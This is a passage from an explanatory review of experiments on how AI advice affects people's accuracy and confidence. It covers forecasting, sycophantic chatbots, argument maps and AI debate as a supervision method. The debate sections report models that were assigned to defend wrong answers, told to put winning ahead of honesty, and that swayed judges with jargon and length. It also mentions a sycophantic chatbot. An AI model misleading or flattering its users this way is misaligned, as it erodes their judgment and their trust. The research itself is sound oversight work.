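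One question complicates this. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and the correct answer is an enormous number. Some people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the overconfident assistant gave far higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, but it is reasonable. It suggests that good forecasting advice adds some accuracy, although the overconfident assistant still provided about 70% of the careful one's benefit.

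Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people gained from discussing explicit numbers with a capable model. A simpler possibility is that most people know very little about hash rates or migration figures, so almost any informed starting number improves on their guess. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. The experiment also had no group without AI. Participants gave each of the six forecasts as a single number with no statement of confidence, so the experiment measured only their conclusions.

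AI systems have since become much better forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one whose results on a standard test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. People could greatly improve their forecasts just by copying a system this good. The harder question is whether their own judgment would improve the system's forecast or make it worse.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small pilot, suggests that both can happen. Teams of three people in Berkeley discussed questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and then each person gave their own probabilities. Only some teams had an AI model. Afterwards, Ming sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

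| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who checked a prior guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than they would have done by answering 50% every time. According to Ming's notes, they used the model to firm up their reasoning instead of challenging it. That would be entrenchment, in which a prior belief becomes more extreme without new evidence. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who just wanted their guess confirmed may have been worse forecasters to begin with. With nine people in the group, the result is only a reason to test for this problem.

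Another 30 people in the pilot used a small model that Ming had adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have copied scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. The Behavioural Insights Team also found that most of the benefit disappeared when the chatbot stopped giving answers. Nine of the 30 reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with nine of 42 in the main groups, a difference too small to show that the questions made people think harder. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

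A more accurate forecast may not lead to a better result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery trial in which AI support improved forecasts of next-day sales and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

### What advice does to confidence

Unlike these trials, other experiments have measured people's confidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no reasoning questions and had them estimate the probability that each of their answers was right. Some people then saw an AI model's answer, some saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, and a comparison group saw nothing new. Everyone could revise their answers and probability estimates afterward.

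Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it raised confidence more. People started out overconfident by about 4 points, and their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. The models were overconfident by at least 20%, and showing their confidence did not reliably improve accuracy. A designer who adds a confidence figure to AI advice should therefore first check that the figure is well calibrated.

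Most of the change came from answers people had been unsure about. On these, seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. Neither changed much on answers they had felt surer of. It makes sense for people to take advice where they feel least certain, but they then trusted the new answer too much. This matters most when people stake more money on answers they feel surer about, because they can then lose more from overconfidence than they gain from the extra correct answers.

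A much broader experiment found that advice changed both conclusions and confidence, without hardening people's initial views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, predicting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, others to one instructed to be more sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter), and the rest had no conversation.

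Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than similar people who had no conversation. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no conversation. This is probably because a flattering reply can still contain facts or objections that the person had missed.

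On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. These figures are on different scales and do not show whether calibration improved. Confidence also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks where the best choice depended on the person's own preferences. The conversation may have helped people work out what they wanted, or only made them feel better about their choice.

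Advice may have less effect when a decision depends mainly on a person's values. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people divided money between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the evidence that AI advice has no effect was also weak. The AI advisers wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and 87% of the AI advisers approved of what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the humans.

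Questions can also lower confidence. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) reports that people tended to hold conspiracy beliefs less firmly after considering their reasons for them and their reservations about them. This is closer to a loss of confidence than to a change of mind, and it resembles the older finding that considering contrary reasons reduces overconfidence.

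### AI versions of "consider the opposite"

Studies of whether people benefit from an AI's counterarguments are easy to confuse with studies of how to correct the AI. Hills asked ChatGPT about the claim that too much choice stops people from choosing. ChatGPT first described the effect as real. It mentioned the evidence against it, including an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero, only after Hills asked, "could you be wrong?" The second answer gives users better material to think about, but Hills did not test whether they then reach better conclusions.

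In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a political issue, such as postal voting or oil drilling. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

Among people using the chatbot, those who defended their own view moved further towards the opposite side than those who argued against it, by 0.20 standard deviations. They also moved further than people who defended their own view in an essay. For people arguing against their own view, the chatbot made no reliable difference to their opinion compared with writing alone. Earlier classroom research had suggested that arguing against yourself would be the better exercise.

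The chatbot always opposed whatever the person was arguing, so people who argued against their own view were also reading a fluent defence of it. That could easily have cancelled some of the benefit of producing opposing arguments, so it is too early to conclude that reading them works better. A cleaner test would have the AI help people build the opposing case without defending their original view.

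In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about the two trolley cases, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgment on switching the track and 37% on pushing the man. People who had been less confident were more likely to reverse, similar to the result in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Trust in AI did not predict who would reverse.

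These are real changes of conclusion, but they don't show better thinking. Each person read an argument against their own view on pushing the man. If people on both sides switch, the group can end up as divided as before, with different people on each side. The experiment also had no comparison group that simply thought again. In the footbridge case, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to switch, which suggests that some gave way because the argument was hard to answer.

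*Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025) is a registered trial with a more informative design. People assess ideas before and after talking to a chatbot, and the planned measurements include their confidence, whether their assessments improve, and whether different people's assessments converge.

### Warnings and questions about the AI's answer

Designers can also keep the recommendation and try to make people examine it. One way is to have the AI explain its answer, though people often accept wrong answers that come with explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, which found that explanations reduced this over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's has worked more reliably. Phrasing the AI's assessment as a question has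 too, and in one study it helped people judge better than explanations did.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three ways of discouraging blind acceptance of AI advice. Its 400 participants answered difficult questions from a law school admission test, then saw AI advice that was right half the time and answered again. Some saw the advice alone, and others saw it with a reminder to verify it. For the rest, the researchers either highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence or removed the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the argument.

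| Version | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Did not switch when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and hiding the answer made people reject more bad advice, but also seemed to make them reject more good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two. No version significantly changed the share of correct final answers. Across all versions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, but it would have reached 62% if people had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves.

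On the law questions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than when they had made the right one. The reminder helped a little here too. Among people who switched to the AI's answer, confidence rose less when that answer was wrong. A one-line warning is easy to add, so it is worth trying. But it did not reliably improve the balance when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, and people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

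The content of a question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out its plan. Before accepting the work, people had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, consider what would happen if a step changed, do both, or do neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel harder. Adding the "what if" questions did not increase the benefit and may have reduced it. But users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that relied on users' opinions to choose between the two would probably have picked the less effective one.

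Choosing what to show people may work better than giving them more to read. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a program that selects the most informative pieces of an AI's analysis for each decision. People made more accurate decisions with it, even compared with groups who saw the same number of pieces.

The timing of AI access can matter as much as what the AI shows people. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision. With only 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, the people who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents, whether or not they got the chatbot for the last 10 minutes. Yet all the groups rated their own critical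 thinking about equally, so an employer relying on staff's self-ratings would have missed the difference.

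## Argument maps

A chatbot usually explains its advice in paragraphs, and readers have to work out which sentence supports which. In an argument map, each claim has its own box, and lines join it to the claims it supports or opposes.

The manager with the failing software project might defend it with a map like this:

- Conclusion: The company should finish the system.
  - Because: The company has already spent £4 million on it, and (unstated) money already spent is a good reason to carry on.
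  - However: Finishing will cost another £2 million and save only £1 million.
    - However: The savings estimate leaves out the Leeds office, which would use the system too.

Each part of the map is meant to expose a particular mistake. Writing down the conclusion stops the manager from shifting to one that is easier to defend, such as "the system is useful", which nobody disputes.

The two premises form a single reason because neither supports the conclusion without the other. Drawing them as separate reasons would make one weak argument look like two. Looking for a reason's missing premise brings out hidden assumptions, and here the hidden assumption is the sunk-cost bias.

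The objection guards against one-sidedness, since a map without any "however" makes it obvious that nobody has looked for contrary reasons. The reply is attached to the objection, so the manager has to ask whether it answers the objection, whereas in conversation having any reply can feel like enough. This reply works only if the Leeds office would save more than £1 million.

The map doesn't show whether the savings estimate is right or how confident she should be. So people could become much better at analysing arguments without reaching more true conclusions, and most research before AI measured only how well they analysed arguments.

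### Courses and tools from before AI

Argument maps date from the nineteenth century, but they became popular only when software made them quick to draw. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that taught critical thinking through mapping. Students' test scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average between the start and end of the course, and by 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. Other research suggests students gain about 0.11 from a semester at college without such a course, and 0.34 from critical-thinking courses in general. But these comparisons involve different students and different tests, and nobody had yet run a randomised trial.

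The size of the gain also depends on the test. Many of the early studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports that when researchers also gave students logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test, the gain on those questions was only about a third as large.

Cullen and colleagues used the law school questions to test their own 12-week seminar at Princeton. Students spent about ten hours a week mapping arguments from philosophy papers, with individual feedback. At the end, the 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly than at the start, compared with 0.5 more among 56 students who did not take the seminar. Seminar students also wrote better essays, according to a marker who did not know who had taken the seminar.

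The researchers could not assign students at random, but they recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place. The bigger problem is that the comparison students had no equally intensive course in analysing arguments without maps, so practice and feedback, rather than the maps, may explain much of the improvement. The law school questions also test whether students can identify what follows from a short passage, or what would weaken it, whether or not the passage is true. A high score therefore shows skill at analysing arguments, but it doesn't show that someone's own beliefs are more often correct.

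Intelligence analysts need to do both, and they have long had structured techniques meant to help, but Dhami et al. (2019) noted little evidence on whether these techniques work. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded four teams to build software for structured reasoning in groups. It planned to test all four platforms, but so many volunteers dropped out that it stopped without usable data. The evidence therefore comes from the teams' own experiments. One of these, *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), found that groups of professional analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on a platform than analysts did with their usual tools, by 1.37 standard deviations. This gain is large, but it is again in the quality of reasoning.

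*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring whether people's conclusions were true, because its problems had correct answers. BARD users draw a network of causes and evidence and enter probabilities, and the software calculates what follows. For example, a wet lawn makes it more likely both that it rained and that someone left a sprinkler on. Learning that it rained should then bring the probability of the sprinkler back down. People often miss that second adjustment, so the software makes it for them.

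Teams using BARD scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher than individuals using ordinary office software. Some of that advantage may come from working in a team, and the scores included points for explanations. But *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people working alone also did better with BARD, by 1.4 standard deviations when only their answers were counted.

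This is good evidence that drawing a diagram can improve conclusions when software does the calculations. However, the problems supplied the probabilities. Korb and colleagues compare BARD to a calculator, which gives the right result only for the numbers people enter. An ordinary argument map does no calculation. *Argument mapping in intelligence analysis* advises against putting a number on every box, because the results might mislead.

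### Maps of an AI's reasoning

A language model can map an argument in seconds, including the argument for its own answer. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such maps help people judge when to believe an AI.

The program Graphionale works in two steps. First, a model (GPT-5.4) takes a question and an answer and breaks the case for that answer into premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion. The map shows each claim in its own box, with lines between boxes to mark support or objection. If the argument works by ruling out other options, those options appear on the map with the evidence against them. Second, the model shortens each claim to a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward" or "Statue of Liberty". Users can open and close branches, and hover over a box to read the full sentence.

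Because the model starts from an answer, it can draw a map for a wrong one, and the map of a bad argument can look as orderly as the map of a good one. The researchers checked 180 maps, a third of them for wrong answers, and found structural faults in only five. But half of the maps for wrong answers contained a faulty inference, and 43% contained false or invented evidence.

In the main experiment, 204 people answered 15 questions each. About half were given verbal problems, such as using a list of someone's activities to work out when that person could have visited a park, or putting seven objects in order from a set of clues. The others were given visual puzzles, in which they chose the picture that completed a pattern. After giving a first answer, people saw the AI's reasoning and could revise their answer. The AI's answer was wrong on five of the 15 questions.

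The researchers randomly assigned people to see the reasoning as a map or as ordinary text with headings and bullet points. They generated the text from the maps, so both versions contained the same argument. The table shows how people with maps differed from people with text. The first four rows are in percentage points and the last three in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
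|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 | No reliable difference |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | No reliable difference | +18.6 |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Followed a right AI or rejected a wrong one | No reliable difference | −16.5 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Helpfulness | No reliable difference | +0.68 |
| Mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

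Wang and colleagues call the first four rows measures of trust calibration, meaning how well people's reliance on the AI matched whether it was right. The experiment could not measure confidence calibration, which is a different thing, because nobody rated how sure they were of their answers.

On verbal problems, argument maps helped people catch the AI's mistakes only when the questions were hard. On those questions, people with maps followed the AI when it was wrong 19.9 percentage points less often, and found the right answer despite it 18.2 points more often. The overall share of appropriate responses rose by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance, so people with maps probably also rejected slightly more of the AI's correct reasoning. The benefit seemed to go mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking, though that analysis was exploratory.

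On visual puzzles, maps made people's decisions worse at both levels of difficulty. Judging from the figures, people with maps ended up roughly 20 percentage points less accurate than people with text. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28 seconds instead of 37, though they rated the maps as more effort to use. For both kinds of task, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions.

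The likely explanation is that people can check a box about someone's timetable directly against the words of the problem. A box about the size or shade of a shape is harder to check, because they have to turn the words back into a picture and compare it with the puzzle. Participants asked for highlights on the puzzle itself, which might work better than a map.

Even the verbal result may not carry over to everyday decisions. These problems contained all the information people needed to check the AI's reasoning. A map of a business plan would include claims about costs and customers that nobody can check by reading the map. A clear layout might make those claims more believable without making them more likely to be true.

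### Maps of the user's own reasoning

The manager needs a map of her own argument, but Graphionale's users read maps of an AI's argument, and the Princeton students drew maps of philosophers' arguments. None of these experiments tested whether a language model can help by mapping a person's own argument. BARD comes closest because its users diagram their own beliefs, but they do so without a language model.

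Drawing an argument map without help is difficult. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts that include a claim, the evidence for it, the rule that makes the evidence relevant, and the conditions under which the claim would fail. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, people found it hard to put arguments into this form, and the method helped them with only one of two articles.

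*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model finds Toulmin's parts in a set of documents and suggests additions to a person's argument. Nothing the model suggests enters the argument until the person accepts it. The person can also set aside a piece of evidence to see how well the claim stands without it.

In one of the team's worked examples, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and they support the claim only if results in mice carry over to people, an assumption that none of the papers states. In the trial with patients, tumours responded in 27.7% of those who received both treatments and 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. A user who counted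 the supporting boxes would have reached the wrong answer unless they also noticed the unstated assumption. The team wrote this example to demonstrate the system, so it does not show that ordinary users would notice it.

Vink and colleagues also ran a qualitative study in which four professionals each saw a guided demonstration of GroundWork and discussed how it compared with their own work. The study did not measure whether GroundWork changed anyone's conclusions or confidence, but the interviews suggest that a map can show two boxes supporting the same claim and leave out that one deserves much more weight. The lawyer gives more weight to a ruling from a higher court, and the immunologist gives less to a paper that has not been through peer review.

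The consultant worried about handing the process over to a model, saying of their usual method, "It is also my way of learning to understand those documents." The university courses lend this worry some support, because their students improved after months of drawing maps themselves. Someone who receives a finished map may save time but learn less.

An AI could also improve the user's argument without telling them. Cullen and colleagues taught students to fill in unstated premises charitably, which is sensible when reading a philosopher. But suppose the manager tells a chatbot that the company has already spent £4 million, and the chatbot adds the premise "the system will pay for itself within three years". Her map now looks sound, but it no longer shows the sunk-cost bias that was her real reason for continuing. She would learn more by writing the missing premise herself before the chatbot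 suggests one.

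## Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

An argument map can show the manager that an objection to her project has no reply. But if one AI system draws the whole map, nothing checks whether it has stated both sides equally well. In AI debate, one system argues for finishing the software, another argues for stopping, and the manager decides which has the better case.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A person, called the judge, hears both systems and decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system.

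### How debate and consultancy work

The details vary, but most experiments follow these steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. The judge picks an answer and rates their confidence in it.
3. The researchers assign one answer to each AI system, so one system has to defend an answer that is wrong.
4. The systems argue for several rounds, often three. Each presents its own case, attacks the other's, and then makes a closing argument. In some experiments the judge can ask questions between rounds.
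5. The judge answers again and gives a new confidence rating.

In consultancy, a single system argues for an answer that the researchers assign it, and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time.

Debate should work better than a single consultant because it always gives the judge reasons against their initial answer, whereas a consultant does so only when it argues for the other answer. People tend to think of reasons for the answer they already hold, but Koriat and colleagues found that only reasons against it improved calibration.

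Debate also makes it harder to hide evidence. A consultant defending the manager's project could describe the £1 million saving and never mention the £2 million still to pay, and the manager would have to think to ask about it. In a debate, the opposing system can bring it up. This helps only if false claims are harder to defend than to refute, and if the judge notices when a refutation succeeds.

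### Early experiments with human debaters

In the first results, from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer debates between people, most of them from a university debating team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations. Judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

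The judges' mistakes suggest why debate did better. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, a more common problem was that the debater with the right answer overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46% of the mistaken judgments. In 25%, including some of the same cases, the judge decided after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

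When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, so debate had no advantage. In consultancy, GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

The judges in these experiments started with no strong opinions because they knew nothing about the stories. To test whether debate can correct a prior belief, researchers needed a subject people already had views about.

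### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged specific claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

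GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, played all the debaters and consultants. Its instructions put winning ahead of complete honesty, and it could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges wrote a question or comment in each of three rounds but could not read the sources themselves. Each session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

The table shows how often judges corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. The counts are calculated from the percentages Rahman and colleagues report.

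| Format and judges' prior beliefs | Sessions | Accuracy | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 232 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 36 | 20 |
| Debate, sceptical | 216 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 38 | 23 |
| **Debate, all** | 448 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 74 | 43 |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 227 | 63.4% → 55.9% | 35 | 52 |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 221 | 59.3% → 64.3% | 44 | 33 |
| **Consultancy, all** | 448 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 79 | 85 |

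Debate did not correct more wrong answers than consultancy. Its advantage came from causing about half as many new errors.

In 71 of the 85 new errors in consultancy, the consultant had argued against a correct answer that the judge already held, so most of these errors had little to do with flattery. Judges whose correct answer was challenged in this way abandoned it about half the time. In a debate, a judge who starts with the right answer always has one system defending it, which probably explains much of the difference between the two formats.

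In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance), a difference the paper emphasises. A statistical test of whether prior beliefs changed debate's advantage was inconclusive, so there is no good reason to reserve debate for people with one set of beliefs.

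Firmly held errors were harder to correct. After a debate, 61.5% of judges who started with a wrong answer and less than 40% confidence switched, compared with 33.3% of those who started wrong with more than 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident errors, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Both starting scores were slightly worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%, and only debate produced a final score better than that.

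In the earlier formula, the part of the score that depends only on accuracy, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), fell from 0.233 to 0.210 in debate. That accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement, and the rest came from confidence that better matched whether the answers were correct. In consultancy this part rose only from 0.237 to 0.240, so the score worsened almost entirely because of changes in confidence. For example, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, compared with 10 points in a debate.

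Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two formats at random, which weakens the comparison despite the number of sessions. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. Starting accuracy and Brier scores were about the same in both formats, so the debate judges don't seem to have known more about the claims, but careful readers may get more out of any argument. The study also had no group that spent 11 minutes rethinking the question without AI, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from reconsidering it.

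### When one adviser is good enough

A consultant that is wrong half the time is useful for testing what a misleading adviser could do, but it doesn't represent an ordinary chatbot well, because a chatbot that can choose its own answer is right far more often on many questions.

The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how reliable a single adviser must be to match a debate. Judges were right in 84% of sessions in which the consultant defended the correct answer, and in 37% of sessions in which it defended the wrong one. If an adviser is right in a share *p* of cases, the expected accuracy of the people it advises is:

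84% × *p* + 37% × (1 − *p*)

This gives about 72% for an adviser that is right three-quarters of the time and 79% for one that is right nine times in ten. An adviser that is right about 70% of the time would do as well as the debates. The estimate assumes people would respond to each argument the same way if the adviser were usually right, which may not be true.

In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested an adviser close to this break-even point. They had 192 people answer questions on law, medicine and an invented language with a chatbot whose own answer was right on three questions out of four. Everyone knew it was usually right. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate, and the rest went straight to the chat.

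Final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the AI's 75%. Reading both sides helped on the questions the AI got wrong. But people who read both sides had Brier scores about 14% worse overall, probably because the arguments made them less willing to trust an AI that was usually right.

Debate therefore makes most sense when the adviser is often wrong or may be pushing one answer. If the manager gets her advice from a chatbot run by the company that sells the software, she has good reason to want a second system to argue against it. If she is asking a reliable chatbot a factual question, a debate could take more of her time and make her doubt a correct answer.

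### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each person judge only once, which avoided one weakness of the COVID-19 experiment. Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions about technologies that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs.

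Each question paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and concluded they were not viable. In the debate, one AI system cited Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976. The other argued that reliable supersonic flight did not exist, so there was nothing to ban. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides.

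The researchers also asked each person about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever been developed, and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong. The table compares people who read a debate on a question with people who discussed a question with a consultant. The counts are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
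|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Corrections | 19 | 16 |
| New errors | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |

As with the COVID-19 claims, the two formats produced similar rates of correction, but debate produced far fewer new errors. Debate's gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while consultancy's small loss could easily be due to chance.

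Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points and their confidence by about 10, while consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without making people any more accurate. People rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so the ratings are not exact probabilities and cannot measure calibration precisely.

The size of debate's benefit is uncertain because the people who read debates did worse than chance beforehand. Those with a wrong general belief answered correctly 20% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it. Those with a correct general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. On a question with two answers, a group that starts far below 50% can improve just by guessing again. After the debate, 53 of the 92 people answered correctly, which is not reliably better than chance.

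However, guessing again cannot explain the whole result. If everyone had guessed again, about half of the 38 people who started with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one, but only four did. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, so people were more likely to change their answer if it was wrong. This experiment also had no group that just thought about the question for longer, so we don't know how many people would have switched after doing that.

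The debate and consultancy groups also differed in their tasks and pay. People in the debate group read finished transcripts, while people in the consultancy group had to think of questions for the AI. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour for the debate and £11.48 for the consultancy, which may have affected how hard people tried. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them.

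Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. This does not establish that the benefit carries over to related questions, although Carro and colleagues present it as a sign that it does. The 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). They also point out that final accuracy was almost the same as in the group that was asked about the debated question. But accuracy on the related question could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better than on the debated one, so most of the benefit might not carry over.

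### Combining several judges

Groups of judges did better than individuals, even when the judges never spoke to each other. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

They then weighted each vote by the person's confidence, so that one very confident person could outvote two doubtful ones. Combining votes this way raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in any format. But it got only two more groups right than an ordinary majority did, 47 against 45. Voting takes little extra effort when several people are already reading the debate, and weighting the votes may not matter much.

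In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion raised their average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues had a third AI system, less capable than the debaters, read the debate and choose the winner. The results varied by model. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model.

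The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate and might be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate.

Rahman and colleagues had found more encouraging results. Their AI judges were right about 70% of the time after debates, the same as people. This rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave the judges the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants and told the debaters about them. Because the results differ so much, a company would need to test its own AI judge on questions with known answers before relying on it.

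### When one debater is better than the other

Both recent experiments used the same model on each side, but in everyday use the sides may be less equal. The manager might write a detailed prompt for the system defending her project and a single line for the other, or give only one of them the company's accounts. She could then mistake a better-prepared argument for a better decision. Giving both systems the same documents and instructions would help, as would running the debate twice with the sides swapped.

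Two copies of one model can also be unequally matched, because one answer may be easier to argue for. If a model has learned to be truthful, it may defend false answers badly, which would make debate look more effective than it is. Michael and colleagues raised a related worry that their human debaters may not have found the most effective ways to mislead a judge. Carro and colleagues recognised that their debaters might drift towards agreement, so they instructed each one to argue a consistent position.

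Presentation can also affect judges' choices. In the detective-story debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), persuasive tricks such as jargon and extra length shifted those choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Questions with more than two answers

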